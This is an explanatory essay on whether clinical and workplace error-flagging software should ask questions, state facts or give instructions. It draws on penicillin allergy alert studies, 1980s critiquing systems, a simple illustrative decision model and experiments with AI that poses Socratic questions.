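# Asking Versus Telling When AI Flags Human Errors

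## What asking and telling mean when a machine corrects a person

Hospitals, airlines and software companies use programs that monitor people at work and intervene when an action looks like a mistake. In a hospital, the program usually runs inside the electronic health record and checks each order a doctor enters. In an aircraft, it tracks nearby traffic, and in a software company, it checks code before a programmer adds it to the product. Designers have to choose whether the program asks a question, states a fact, tells the person what to do or blocks the person's action. This choice may affect whether the person notices the error, whether they follow the machine when it is wrong, and who is responsible for the result.

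### One order, five wordings

A doctor orders penicillin for a patient whose record lists a penicillin allergy. The software could respond in any of five ways.

| Step | Words on the screen | What the doctor can do next |
|---|---|---|
| Question | "What happened when this patient last took penicillin?" | Answer, then keep or change the order |
| Statement of fact | "This patient's record lists a penicillin allergy." | Keep or change the order |
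| Recommendation | "Consider an antibiotic outside the penicillin family." | Follow the advice or decline it |
| Command | "Cancel this order." | Comply or disobey |
| Hard stop | "This order needs a second prescriber's signature." | Cancel, or wait for the signature |

Asking means putting a question to the person and leaving the answer and the action to them. Informing means stating a fact or a problem without asking anything or naming an action. Telling means naming the action the person should take, whether as a mild recommendation or a flat command.

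A hard stop prevents the action until someone with authority releases it. *Preventing Overrides of Severe Drug Allergy Alerts Initiative* (Abu Esba, Al Moaiseib and colleagues, 2024) describes one in a Saudi government hospital network. It applies only when the order matches the exact ingredient in an allergy entry that lists a severe symptom, such as anaphylaxis (a sudden, life-threatening allergic reaction). The prescriber must then cancel the order or send it to another prescriber, who approves or rejects it. An approval automatically adds an order for an anaphylaxis kit.

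Most allergy alerts are soft stops, which interrupt the person but let them dismiss the alert and continue. Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026), in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, describe the soft stop used at the University of Alabama at Birmingham's hospital. The alert halts order entry, and the doctor either accepts it or continues with the order and picks a reason from a menu.

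So the five steps combine the wording on the screen with how much control the software has over the order. A soft stop, for example, can carry a question, a fact or a command. If a hospital changes the wording and the level of control at the same time, it will not learn which one changed its doctors' behaviour.

Informing and asking make quite different demands, although people often group them as "not telling" because neither names an action. A doctor can read that the record lists an allergy and click past it in a second, but to answer a question about the reaction, the doctor has to look it up or admit to not knowing. The software must have a fact to state it, but it can ask about the reaction precisely because nobody filled in that field.

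Fischer, Schraffenberger and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Questions for Critical Reflection in Machine-Assisted Decision-Making*, give an example from a 2023 experiment by Danry and colleagues. The statement was that the patient has the flu because of a headache, and the question was whether it follows from a headache that the patient has the flu. The content barely differs, yet participants were better at judging the logic when they read the question. Cockpit research compares a status display, which shows the condition (informing), with a command display, which shows the action to take (telling). If pilots did better with the status display, that would support informing over telling but would not be evidence about questions.

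Some real alerts both inform and instruct. According to *Impact of silencing automated penicillin cross-reactivity alerts on perioperative antibiotic prescribing* (2025), most American record systems warn a surgeon who orders the antibiotic cefazolin for a patient with a penicillin allergy that the allergy exists and that cephalosporins, the family cefazolin belongs to, are contraindicated. The part about the allergy is information, but doctors read "contraindicated" as an instruction not to give the drug, even though it is phrased as a fact.

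### Three uses of a question

Designers put questions on screens to get a fact the system lacks, to make the person think again, or to give an instruction politely.

A question in a penicillin alert could obtain a useful fact, such as what reaction the patient had. In the interviews behind *Rationalizing antibiotic prescribing for bacterial pneumonia in patients with reported penicillin allergy* (2025), one hospital doctor complained that the alert does not show the reaction, and that some entries might not be true allergies. A senior colleague thought that more than half of junior doctors never look the reaction up, because doing so takes extra steps. Yet a mild rash in childhood and a collapse last year call for different orders. Asking the doctor for the patient's drug history, by contrast, would waste the doctor's time, since the system could supply it. *Mandatory linking of penicillin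 allergy "safety alert" with beta-lactam medication history* (2025) argues that record systems should connect the alert to the list of related drugs the patient has already taken without trouble.

A question meant to make the person think again works differently, since the software may already have the answer or not need it. Any benefit comes from the person's effort to answer. Fischer and colleagues build on the Socratic method, in which a teacher probes a student's assumptions, reasons and alternatives with openings such as "Why do you assume…?" and "What else should we consider?" For the penicillin order, such a question might be "If the allergy entry is accurate, what is likely to happen after the first dose?" Fischer and colleagues mainly have in mind a doctor who has just received a machine's recommendation, so their questions test the doctor's trust in the machine. When software flags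 an error, the same sort of question tests the doctor's own plan.

A question with only one welcome answer may be a real question or an instruction, and the wording alone does not settle which. Suppose the software asks a doctor, "Are you sure you want to order penicillin?" If answering "yes" sends the order through, the software has asked, but if it brings up the same box again or sends a notice to the head of department, the software has told the doctor to cancel.

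Requests for a reason are harder to classify as asking or telling. An accountable justification is a prompt that asks for a written reason before a discouraged action and stores the answer in the record. The question is real, but knowing that colleagues may read the answer pushes the doctor towards compliance. Simpler versions are common. A review that Abu Esba and colleagues cite found that 13 of 14 hospital allergy systems let users go ahead despite an alert if they entered a reason. Doctors in Birmingham told Masud and colleagues in informal conversations that false alerts are so frequent that prescribers often expect them and pick a meaningless reason, such as the default option. The prompt then no longer collects information or makes the prescriber think.

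### Precision, overrides and reliance

Precision is the share of a system's alerts that point to a real error, and it is low for penicillin allergy alerts. According to *Impact of silencing*, about 32 million people in the United States have a reported penicillin allergy, and 95% of them can tolerate the drug. The review *Drug allergy* (2025) puts the share who can tolerate it at 90% among patients who undergo further evaluation. If doctors order penicillin about as often for the truly allergic as for the wrongly labelled, alerts on every penicillin order for patients with a reported allergy would have a precision of between 5 and 10%.

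Alerts that go beyond exact matches may often be unnecessary. Of the 101,492 drug allergy alerts that Masud and colleagues counted in 2023, only 9.7% were for the exact drug in the allergy entry, and the rest were for a related drug. In 70% of cases the patient had received the triggering drug before, and in 52% they had received it after the allergy was recorded. Masud and colleagues infer that the hospital could perhaps safely suppress between half and two thirds of the alerts. This assumes that the patients tolerated the earlier doses, which a record of administration does not prove.

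An override means going ahead despite an alert, whether rightly or wrongly. A doctor who gets an allergy alert for penicillin is right to override it if the patient took the drug last month without trouble. The Saudi hospitals built their hard stop after a prescriber, a pharmacist and a nurse all wrongly bypassed an allergy alert and the patient was harmed. Doctors override the great majority of allergy alerts, but the override rate alone does not show how many of those overrides are correct.

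Alert fatigue is the decline in a person's response to alerts after they have received many, especially useless ones. A doctor who has dismissed twenty false penicillin warnings may dismiss the next one unread. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) points out that researchers use the term for two mechanisms. In cognitive overload, the person has too much information and too little time to pick out what matters. In desensitisation, the person responds less and less to an alert because it has become familiar. A hospital with an overload problem should cut uninformative alerts, while one with a desensitisation problem might benefit from retiring old alerts or changing how they look.

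Overreliance is the opposite failure, accepting the machine's advice when it is wrong. It is the measurable form of deference, and the European Union's AI Act requires that people who oversee high-risk systems be able to stay aware of their own tendency towards it. A surgeon who drops cefazolin because of the alert has over-relied if the patient would have tolerated the drug. *Impact of silencing* cites a study in which 92% of patients without a penicillin allergy received cefazolin, against 12% of those with one on their chart. Surgeons can read the chart without any alert, so the alert cannot account for the whole gap. But when hospitals silenced such alerts, cephalosporin prescribing rose and adverse reactions did not. The mistake matters because patients with a penicillin label who receive other antibiotics have more infections after surgery. The three hospitals in *Cephalosporin use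 and patient outcomes following removal of penicillin–cephalosporin cross-reactivity alerts* (2026) switched the alert off altogether in July 2023.

Responsibility shifting happens when responsibility for a decision, felt or formal, moves from the person who acts to the machine or to someone else. The Saudi co-signature does this openly, since the second prescriber now shares the decision. It could also shift responsibility unintentionally if the prescriber counts on the co-signer to catch a mistake while the co-signer assumes that the prescriber had a good reason. Fischer and colleagues tie responsibility to knowing one's reasons, both to guide what one does next and to account for it afterwards. On that view, a doctor who cancelled an order only because the screen showed the instruction "cancel" can give little account of the decision, however a court would treat the instruction.

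### The critiquing programs of the 1980s

The argument against telling goes back to the early days of medical computing. Most early programs followed what van der Lei (1991), in *Critiquing Based on Computer-Stored Medical Records*, calls the consultation model, in which the program takes in data about the patient, asks the doctor questions and then gives advice. *A Multimedia Interactive Education System for Prostate Cancer Patients* (2004) describes how MYCIN, a Stanford program of the mid-1970s for bacterial blood infections and meningitis, worked this way. MYCIN asked the doctor many questions to gather facts, then told the doctor what it advised. Teach and Shortliffe, in *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, cite an observation from 1970 that physicians saw such aids as a threat to their jobs and professional standing.

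Perry Miller, an anaesthesiologist at Yale, reversed the procedure with a program called ATTENDING, which he described in *Critiquing Anesthetic Management* (1983). The doctor entered an anaesthetic plan before the operation, and the program commented on it. According to Gertner's *Critiquing* (1994), ATTENDING was the first program to be called a "critiquing system". It represented the choices in an anaesthetic plan as a hierarchy of decisions and subdecisions, linked to the implications of particular medical problems for anaesthesia. It used this information to assess the risks of the doctor's plan, suggest alternatives and generate a prose critique, which also confirmed the acceptable decisions.

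In *Medical Plan-Analysis* (1983), Miller objected that other systems had the effect of "trying to tell a physician how to practice medicine". Gertner explains the objection. Medicine often has no single correct plan, because a good choice depends on the doctor's experience and on details about the patient that are hard to program. A doctor who is given "the right answer" may take it too literally and skip the evaluation, or may disagree with it so often that the program falls out of use. Researchers today would call the first problem overreliance, and the second is closely related to alert fatigue.

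Critiquing, however, is different from asking. ATTENDING informed doctors about risks and recommended alternatives. Gertner treats each plan the doctor enters as an implicit question to the machine: "Is this (partial) plan acceptable in the current situation?" Miller changed who proposes first, which is a separate choice from how the machine words its reply.

The first version of ONCOCIN, a program that applied cancer treatment protocols, presented its own plan, and doctors complained about having to justify every departure from it. In response, the developers switched to critiquing. The revised program worked out a plan but withheld it, asked the doctor for theirs, compared the two step by step and offered to explain the significant differences. Hospitals that now demand a reason for each override have brought back the requirement that ONCOCIN's users complained about.

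Other programs did not require the user to submit a plan. Hagglund (1993), in *Introducing expert critiquing systems*, includes HELP among the variants. This hospital system checked treatment decisions and raised an alert when it detected a contraindication, much as the allergy pop-up does. Van der Lei's HyperCritic commented on the treatment of high blood pressure using only the information already in general practitioners' records. Hagglund also lists critics for circuit designs and Lisp programs, early systems related to automated code review.

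One objection is that if the program's plan is better than the doctor's, there is no reason to wait for the doctor's. Gertner's own figures support this to some extent. Expert judges found the actual care of injured patients unacceptable in 14 of 97 cases, and the plans of a program called TraumAID unacceptable in only 4. Gertner still preferred a critique, arguing that doctors would resist a machine that took over their judgement, and that in an emergency they have no attention to spare for advice they do not need. These were arguments about design, and Miller himself wrote of "potential" advantages when ATTENDING was an experimental tool for teaching trainees.

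### What each kind of evidence can show

Few studies since then have directly compared a question with an instruction, and the methods researchers use support different conclusions. In a laboratory experiment, researchers can keep the content fixed and change only the wording, as with the flu and the headache, so they can attribute a difference in results to the wording. But participants usually have little at stake, and the experimenter decides how often the machine is wrong. Flight simulators and written patient cases let researchers study professionals on problems with a known right answer, but people in a simulator expect something to go wrong. A randomised trial in a working clinic can show that an intervention changed what doctors did. But if the intervention combined new wording with new timing or a new interruption, researchers cannot tell from the trial which part caused the change.

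Usage records cover far more decisions than any experiment, but they don't record whether a doctor who went ahead despite an alert was right. Ancker and colleagues had more than a million alerts shown to 112 primary care clinicians, too many to review by hand, so they counted repeats of the same alert for the same patient in the same year as a stand-in for uninformative alerts. The reasons doctors enter for overriding alerts can't replace such a review if many of them are just the default option.

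Accident reports describe events in detail, including who saw which warning and what they did next. Investigators write them only after harm or a near miss, so the Saudi case of three people bypassing one alert doesn't show how often the same behaviour did no damage. Surveys and interviews record what people remember and prefer. One doctor in the penicillin interviews said it was always better to have the alert than not, although others found it uninformative. These answers help a hospital predict which alerts its staff will tolerate, but they don't show how many errors the alerts prevent.

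## Theories of when a question beats an instruction

The choice between asking and telling depends heavily on how often the software is right when it flags an error. When errors are rare, most alerts can be false even if the software is good at spotting errors.

### Why rare errors produce false alerts

Suppose doctors enter 10,000 orders, and 200 of them (2%) contain an error. The software catches 90% of the errors, producing 180 correct alerts. It also flags 10% of the 9,800 correct orders, producing 980 false alerts. The doctors see 1,160 alerts, and precision is 180 ÷ 1,160, or about 16%.

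If the software caught all 200 errors, its precision would rise only to 17%. Halving the share of correct orders that it flags, from 10% to 5%, would raise precision to 27%. Without either change, the software would reach 50% precision on a ward where 10% of orders contain an error, so a precision figure from one hospital may not hold at another.

Medical prediction programs show the same pattern. According to *Machine Learning Models for Glycemic Prediction*, a review of software that forecasts blood sugar problems in people with diabetes, a positive prediction raises a 5% risk to about 17% and a 30% risk to about 62%. In *Development of Machine Learning Systems to Predict Cancer-Related Symptoms*, 28.5% of the alarms for worsening nausea were right, against a base rate of 9.2%. These programs forecast patient outcomes rather than detect staff errors. *Quality of Decision Support in Computerized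 Provider Order Entry* found that prescribing alerts had a precision of 20% to 40% in published studies. It also describes a study in which doctors who received alerts took 1.6 days longer to stop a harmful drug than doctors who received none, and suggests alert fatigue as a possible reason.

### A model with invented numbers

A simple model can show how precision affects the choice of style. Its numbers are for illustration only and come from no study. The average value of one alert is

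value = p·f·L − (1 − p)·g·M − t

where p is precision, f is the share of real errors that the person corrects after the alert, and g is the share of correct actions that the person wrongly changes. L is the loss avoided by correcting an error, M is the loss caused by changing a correct action, and t is the cost of the person's time. Showing no alert has a value of zero.

Let L and M both be 100. Suppose that people usually obey an instruction, right or wrong, so telling has f = 0.9 and g = 0.6, and that reading it takes little time (t = 1). A question takes longer to answer (t = 4), and some people answer it badly, so f is only 0.7. But people with a good reason for their action mostly keep to it, so g is 0.1.

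| Precision | Telling | Asking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 81 − 6 − 1 = 74 | 63 − 1 − 4 = 58 |
| 0.3 | 27 − 42 − 1 = −16 | 21 − 7 − 4 = 10 |

Compared with asking, telling gains 20 on each real error, loses 50 on each false alert and saves 3 in time on every alert. If p is the share of alerts that flag real errors (the precision), the two styles break even when 20p + 3 = 50(1 − p), which gives p = 47/70, or about 0.67. Telling is better than asking only above that precision.

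Asking is better than silence only when precision is above about 18%, and telling is better than silence only when it is above about 41%. The software with 16% precision is below both thresholds. Over its 1,160 alerts, asking would lose 1,840 units and telling would lose 43,760, so its designers should reduce false alerts before they work on the wording. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about support information in general. It proves that the best policy is to show the information only when doing so is expected to reduce the person's decision risk by more than a threshold amount. On benchmark datasets, such a policy did better than always or never showing the information.

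The idea of separate thresholds for silence, asking and acting dates back to at least 1999, when Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* described LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule an appointment. LookOut did nothing when the probability was low, asked when it was middling, and opened the calendar and filled in the details when it was high. Asking was better in the middle range because a needless question usually annoys the user less than a needless action. Acting was better at high probabilities because a question would only delay an action the user probably wanted.

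LookOut's users knew whether they wanted an appointment, so their answer settled the matter, but a doctor who has made a mistake may answer an alert's question about it confidently and wrongly. The designer of an alert also controls the decision only through how the person responds to it. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* (2024) includes this limit in its model, in which the software can recommend one of two treatments or make no recommendation and leave the person to choose.

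### Time pressure, expertise and stakes

The break-even point moves when the people or the stakes change. Each row below changes only the numbers it mentions.

| Situation | Change to the numbers | Asking beats silence above | Telling beats asking above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | None | 0.18 | 0.67 |
| Rushed user | Time costs five times as much | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| Rushed user who also obeys more | Telling's g rises to 0.7 as well | 0.38 | 0.56 |
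| Novice | Asking's f falls to 0.4 | 0.28 | 0.47 |
| Expert | Telling has f = 0.85 and g = 0.3; asking has f = 0.8 and g = 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.73 |
| Very costly errors | L rises to 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.19 |

Time pressure favours telling because a question takes longer, but it may also make people more likely to follow the AI, which makes wrong instructions more harmful. In a pathology experiment, *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), participants' average reliance on the AI's advice rose from 0.49 to 0.55 under time pressure, while their confidence hardly changed. Horvitz points out that being busy can also affect when a program should step in, in either direction. If a user is in a hurry, failing to help does more harm, so the program should act at a lower probability that the user wants help. If a user is absorbed in another task, an unwanted interruption does more harm, so the threshold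 should rise.

A novice may not know enough to answer a question, so a question corrects fewer of a novice's errors. An expert can answer the question and is also more likely to reject a bad instruction. But experts reject good instructions too. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of tutoring decisions, found that experts sometimes failed to follow correct suggestions from the AI. In the model, this lowers f for telling, which gives a designer another reason to ask experts instead of telling them.

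In the last row, a missed error is ten times as bad as a wrongly changed action, and telling is better at any precision above 0.19. A collision warning clearly fits this case, since an unnecessary climb does far less harm than a crash. A penicillin warning is harder to place, because a severe allergic reaction is much worse than a second-choice antibiotic, but most patients with an allergy label would have tolerated the drug.

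The model's main weakness is that it treats f and g as fixed. Alert fatigue probably makes f fall as precision falls. A hospital would have to measure both for its own staff, then again after the alert has run for some months.

### What happens to the second judgement

The gap in g between the styles fits an argument about independence. When a doctor enters an order and a program checks it, the hospital has two judgements of that order. Suppose each is wrong about one order in ten. If their mistakes are unrelated, at least one of them is right about 99 orders in a hundred. But if the doctor always follows the program, the final decision is wrong one time in ten, the same as with the program alone.

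In practice, human and AI errors partly overlap. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), groups of three people judged the same AI safety items as an AI model, and the two were right about equally often (62.5% for the groups and 65.3% for the model). The correlation between human and model errors was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between the errors of two AI models. On 78% to 79% of the items, at least one of the two was right. If a person and a model each erred on one order in ten, a correlation of 0.41 would mean that both were wrong on about 4.7% of orders (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.41 × 0.1 × 0.9), compared with 1% if their errors were independent and 10% if they always erred together. The team benefits only if someone can work out which of the two is right when they disagree.

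By the time an error alert appears, the doctor has already made a first judgement by placing the order. If the alert is an instruction to cancel the order, the doctor can comply without reconsidering the reasons for it. A question about those reasons is harder to answer without reconsidering them. Cognitive forcing protects independent judgement at an earlier stage, by making people commit to an answer before they see the machine's.

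Advice may also keep people from admitting that they are unsure. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports experiments in which people suspended judgement less often when they had AI advice, even if the advice was wrong. An alert could similarly remove the doubt that would lead a doctor to check the record.

Even a perfectly rational person can make worse decisions after receiving advice. Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, model someone who gets advice and then chooses how much more evidence to gather. In their example, a treatment helps severe cases a lot, helps low-risk cases a little and harms patients with a contraindication. Without advice, the doctor would order tests. Advice can make the doctor confident enough to skip them, although the tests would have led to better treatment on average. Skipping them is still sensible because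 tests take effort, but Chen and colleagues don't count that effort when they measure decision quality.

They also prove that, in their model, advice never lowers the average quality of a rational person's decisions when there are only two possible states of the world, such as an order being right or wrong. The penicillin order has more than two states, since the patient may have a dangerous allergy, a mild one or none at all. But the finding that advice can make decisions worse applies to any signal that changes beliefs, including a stated fact, so it supports caution about all alerts and only indirectly supports asking questions.

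*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that people are rational. In its model, people treat the AI's advice as independent confirmation even when it rests on evidence they have already seen. A doctor who reads "penicillin allergy" in the chart and then sees an allergy alert may feel doubly sure, though both come from the same years-old entry. Amin and colleagues show that this double counting can make decisions worse even when the AI's advice is informative. When the evidence overlaps moderately, people do better without a weak AI and benefit only once the AI is good enough to outweigh the double counting.

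A question that asks for a fact missing from the chart, such as the patient's past reaction, would add new evidence. Informing could also help if the alert stated where its information came from and the doctor recognised the entry. Amin and colleagues' model includes neither remedy, as it does not vary the wording of the advice. Their model also limits the independence argument, because in it an AI that keeps improving eventually decides better alone than with a person's help if people do not get better at using it.

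### Resistance to orders

In psychology, reactance is the resistance people feel when someone threatens their freedom to choose. If an instruction provokes it, a person may keep a wrong order partly because the software told them to cancel it. *Investigating the Effects of Threatening Language, Message Framing, and Reactance* lists "you must" and "you have to" as typical threatening phrases, and "you may" and "consider" as gentler ones. All four phrases introduce a specific action, so most research on reactance compares blunt telling with mild telling.

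The average effects are real but small. *Message effects on psychological reactance* (2025) combined 33 studies and found that threatening language had a correlation of 0.20 with reactance and 0.21 with anger. Anger had a correlation of −0.23 with persuasion. If threatening language affected persuasion only by making people angry, its effect would be about −0.05, the product of the two anger correlations. *Words that trigger* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) combined 35 studies of health messages with 10,658 participants and found that the results varied significantly with age, gender and type of sample. These numbers may well not apply to surgeons. People who receive a health leaflet have not agreed to take orders, whereas following procedures is part of a pilot's or a nurse's job, so pilots' own ratings of commands and hints are a closer test.

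Politeness theory explains why people so often phrase an instruction as a question. Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson, who developed it in the 1970s and 1980s, used the word "face" for two wants: to have others' approval and to be free of interference. A correction threatens both. In their account, the seriousness of the threat is the sum of the social distance between speaker and listener, the listener's power over the speaker and the size of the imposition, and speakers tend to be more indirect as that sum grows. A junior nurse might therefore ask a consultant "Did you want the full dose?" when the nurse means "That dose is too high." It isn't clear what values to give these factors when the speaker is a program, which has no job to lose and no standing to protect. But its correction can still hurt the listener's pride, and an indirect correction is easier to miss.

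*Polite But Boring?* (Cox, Wester and van Berkel, 2026) tested polite wording in a chatbot. Its 158 participants imagined that they were about to go against a recommendation, for instance by eating fast food despite high blood pressure. A direct chatbot replied with sentences such as "You should not buy a new larger television." A polite one might ask whether the person had considered a lighter meal. On seven-point scales, the polite chatbot scored lower for anger (1.73 against 2.45) and for threat to freedom (2.00 against 2.75), and higher for persuasiveness (3.44 against 2.62).

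The result supports gentle wording but provides little evidence about asking. Many of the polite messages were suggestions rather than questions, and those phrased as questions still named the action. The researchers had instructed the chatbot not to ask follow-up questions. Participants' reports of whether the message grabbed their attention and made them stop and think did not differ significantly between styles. Because the chatbot always corrected people towards the recommended behaviour, the experiment bears on f, the correction of real errors, and cannot show whether politeness protects people when the machine is wrong. It also measured feelings about imaginary choices rather than actual behaviour.

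Bluntness may have advantages in some settings. Cox and colleagues cite a study by Rea and colleagues in which polite exercise robots seemed friendly but sometimes insincere, while impolite ones made people exercise harder. They also cite Metzger and colleagues, who found that people trusted chatbots more when the chatbots communicated with high authority. That extra trust is a risk for designers worried about overreliance.

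### Whether questions change what people do

A separate line of research, on the question-behaviour effect, suggests that merely asking people about a behaviour makes them more likely to do it. In one study, asking students whether they intended to exercise raised the share who reported exercising two months later from 14% to 26%. Wood, Conner and colleagues (2015), in *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior*, combined 116 tests and found an average effect of 0.24 standard deviations. An effect of that size would raise the share of people doing something from 50% to roughly 60%.

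Later estimates of the effect were smaller. Miles, Rodrigues and colleagues (2020), in *Asking questions changes health-related behavior*, combined 43 randomised trials with about 104,000 participants and found an effect of 0.06, which would raise 50% to about 52%. They also found signs that trials with positive results were more likely to be published. The effect was −0.02, indistinguishable from zero, in the six preregistered trials, but 0.07 in the 22 trials they rated as having a low risk of bias. Wood and colleagues' review included consumer and charitable behaviour, whereas this one covered only health. Rodrigues, French and Sniehotta (2016), in a commentary with the same title as Wood and colleagues' review, concluded that the case for using the effect in public health was limited.

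The effect is also narrow. The typical question is about something desirable the person might do in the coming weeks, and Wood and colleagues found larger effects for easy, socially desirable behaviour and for students. A question about a drug order concerns an action already under way, and the doctor already intends to treat the patient well. If such a question works, it is probably because it prompts the doctor to recheck the evidence, a mechanism these studies did not examine.

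Motivational interviewing comes closer to a direct comparison of asking and telling. William Miller introduced it in 1983 to help people with alcohol problems. A trained counsellor helps clients explore their own reasons for and against change, instead of telling them why and how to change. Ordinary treatment often includes plain advice to stop.

Cochrane's *Does motivational interviewing help people reduce their use of alcohol*, a 2023 review of 93 studies with 22,776 participants, found that motivational interviewing may reduce substance use for a short time compared with no treatment. It made little or no difference compared with ordinary treatment, which included advising people to stop. It did slightly worse than ordinary treatment right afterward, with an effect of −0.14, and slightly better at medium-term follow-up, with an effect of 0.12. *Effectiveness of Motivational Interviewing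 on adult behaviour change* (Frost, Campbell and colleagues, 2018) covered 104 reviews of many kinds of behaviour. Of 155 comparisons, 11 showed a benefit backed by moderate-quality evidence, and these benefits were small and mostly short-term.

The theory fits what clients say in these sessions better than what they do afterwards. According to a meta-analysis summarised in *Mechanisms of Motivational Interviewing for Antiretroviral Medication Adherence in People with HIV*, clients argued more against change when counsellors advised, confronted or directed them, but also when counsellors used the recommended methods. The amount of talk in favour of change did not predict behaviour, although its share of the conversation did. An hour with a counsellor is also very different from an on-screen message. Motivational interviewing is meant for people who are ambivalent about changing a habit, and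 a doctor who overlooked an allergy has no such ambivalence to resolve.

### Leading questions, withheld facts and ritual clicks

Questions can steer people as much as instructions do. In *Active Ingredients and Mechanisms of Change in Motivational Interviewing for Medication Adherence*, a study of counselling for patients with schizophrenia, questions about not taking medication led patients to argue against change 58% of the time and for it 8% of the time. Questions that covered both sides led them to argue for change 36% of the time and against it 19%. In *Do you truly feel pleasant?*, people reported feeling better after exercise when the question was phrased positively than when it was phrased negatively. So the same doctor may answer "Is there any reason to change this order?" differently from "Is there any reason to keep this order?"

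A question's wording can also make it easier to answer honestly. *A guilt-free strategy increases self-reported non-compliance with COVID-19 preventive measures* reports a Canadian survey in which face-saving wording raised admissions of breaking government rules by about 10 percentage points, and admissions of risky but permitted behaviour by about 3 points. A prompt that treats a missed allergy check as an ordinary oversight might get more truthful answers than "Did you check the allergy list?", although admitting a lapse in a survey has fewer consequences than admitting one in a hospital record.

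A question can also hide information the software already has, such as a record of a collapse after penicillin last year, and so delay the correction. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) values a question by comparing the expected result across the possible answers with the result of going ahead without asking, then subtracting the burden of the question. A question adds only burden if every possible answer would lead to the same order. The software can instead state the fact first and then ask for the information it lacks: "The record lists a collapse after penicillin last year. Do you have evidence that the entry is wrong?"

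A question may also imply that the doctor is wrong. If the software asks only when it detects a possible mistake, doctors will learn to take a question as a correction, and some will change correct orders to be safe. If this raises g for asking from 0.1 to 0.4 in the model, asking beats silence only above a precision of 0.40, and telling beats asking above about 0.43, so asking is the best choice only in that narrow range. The software could weaken the signal by sometimes questioning orders it hasn't flagged, but that would take up more of the doctors' time. Questions can also provoke resistance. Wood and colleagues note that people may see questions about how much they would regret a choice as blatant manipulation.

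The last danger is that people may click an answer without thinking about the question. The Birmingham doctors who picked a meaningless override reason from a menu were formally answering a question. Suppose a click takes as little time as reading an instruction (t = 1), corrects only one error in ten and never changes a correct order. At a precision of 0.9, asking is then worth 8, compared with 58 when people really answer and 74 for telling. Requiring a typed answer makes a meaningless reply take more effort, but it also takes time from every doctor whose order was correct. People can click through an instruction without thinking too, but it still shows the right action to anyone who reads it.

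## Laboratory experiments with AI that asks questions

Testing the effect of a message's form requires changing the form while keeping the content fixed. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023) came closest to doing this in *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*. They asked 204 people to judge whether statements on socially divisive subjects were logically valid. Depending on the condition, participants received no help, an AI system's explanation, or the same kind of information phrased as a question. Fischer and colleagues illustrate the experiment with a medical example about a headache and the flu instead of these statements.

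Microsoft's *AI-framed questioning*, a page of guidance for software designers, reproduces one of the items. The item was a claim that government action cannot bring about equality of opportunity, supported by the statement that Britain had ended up repealing a 2010 equality bill. Participants who received no feedback saw only this. The question version began "If one bill in Britain did not lead to equality of opportunity" and asked whether it follows that other government actions cannot do so either. Phrased as an explanation, the same feedback would be that the argument is invalid because the failure of one bill does not rule out other measures.

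Participants recognised flawed arguments significantly more often with the AI's questions than with its explanations or no feedback. The MIT Media Lab project page, *AI Systems that Use Questioning to Improve Critical Thinking*, also reports that the questions made people want more information before making up their minds.

### An AI that was never wrong

The AI in this experiment was always correct, so participants could have scored perfectly by agreeing with it every time. In the previous section's model, telling beats asking when precision is high, so it is surprising that the question did better than the explanation on flawed arguments. Participants evidently did not just accept the explanation. A plausible reason is that, on a divisive subject, people discount a machine that contradicts their own side and find it harder to dismiss a flaw they have spotted themselves, but other reasons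 would fit the result too.

Because the AI in the experiment never erred, participants had no wrong advice to accept, so the experiment provides no evidence about overreliance. Microsoft nevertheless presents the question format as a technique that could reduce overreliance. In the same guidance, Microsoft warns that such measures can backfire and tells designers to test them with their actual users, which is sound advice given how little the experiment covers.

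The paper's abstract and the project page both report the gain on flawed statements. This gain could come from better judgement or just from more suspicion. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people without help judge 60% of flawed statements and 80% of valid ones correctly, and that a question raises their accuracy on flawed statements to 75%. If their accuracy on valid statements stays at 80%, they have become better at telling good arguments from bad. If it falls to 65%, they have only become more willing to answer "invalid", and their overall score on equal numbers of each kind is still 70%. The phrase "Does it follow that…?" invites the answer "no", so the accuracy on valid statements is needed to rule out the second explanation.

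Even if participants judged the valid statements accurately, that would not show how people respond to false alarms, because the AI also assessed those statements correctly. A false penicillin alert, by contrast, casts doubt on a doctor's correct order. Measuring that effect would require an AI that questions sound arguments as well as flawed ones.

The participants were also laypeople judging arguments for a study, with no patient or aircraft depending on the answer. They could work out whether one failed bill proves a general rule from the words on the screen alone, but many questions at work are harder to answer.

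### Questions that people cannot answer

Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with the same materials, and the closest later test suggests the opposite. In *It Matters How You Say It* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026), 98 people judged 40 factual claims as true or false and said how sure they were of each answer. They could then ask for advice, which they did 77% of the time, and revise their answer. The advice came in eight styles, with five claims for each style.

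The plainest advice was the most relevant evidence from Wikipedia, while the Socratic advice was a question about a gap in that evidence. For the claim that Phil Knight created the shoe company ASICS, the evidence was that he co-founded Nike, and the Socratic question was "How are Nike and ASICS connected?"

The plain statements significantly improved accuracy, but the Socratic questions did not significantly improve it (p = 0.57). People revised their answers 80% of the time after a plain statement and 63% of the time after a question. After plain statements, roughly 78% of revisions moved towards the truth, exceeding the share that moved away from it by 56 percentage points. After questions, about 53% moved towards the truth, and the gap was 7 points. People also took 18 seconds longer per claim with the questions than with the plain statements.

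Sabouri and colleagues suggest that participants who could not answer the question kept their opinion. This would help explain the difference from the 2023 experiment. People can work out that one failed bill proves little, but they cannot work out who founded ASICS if they don't already know. A question can prompt people to use what they know, but it doesn't supply the facts they lack. For the penicillin order, "What happened when this patient last took penicillin?" helps a doctor who can look up the reaction or ask the patient. It is of little use when the patient is unconscious and the record is empty.

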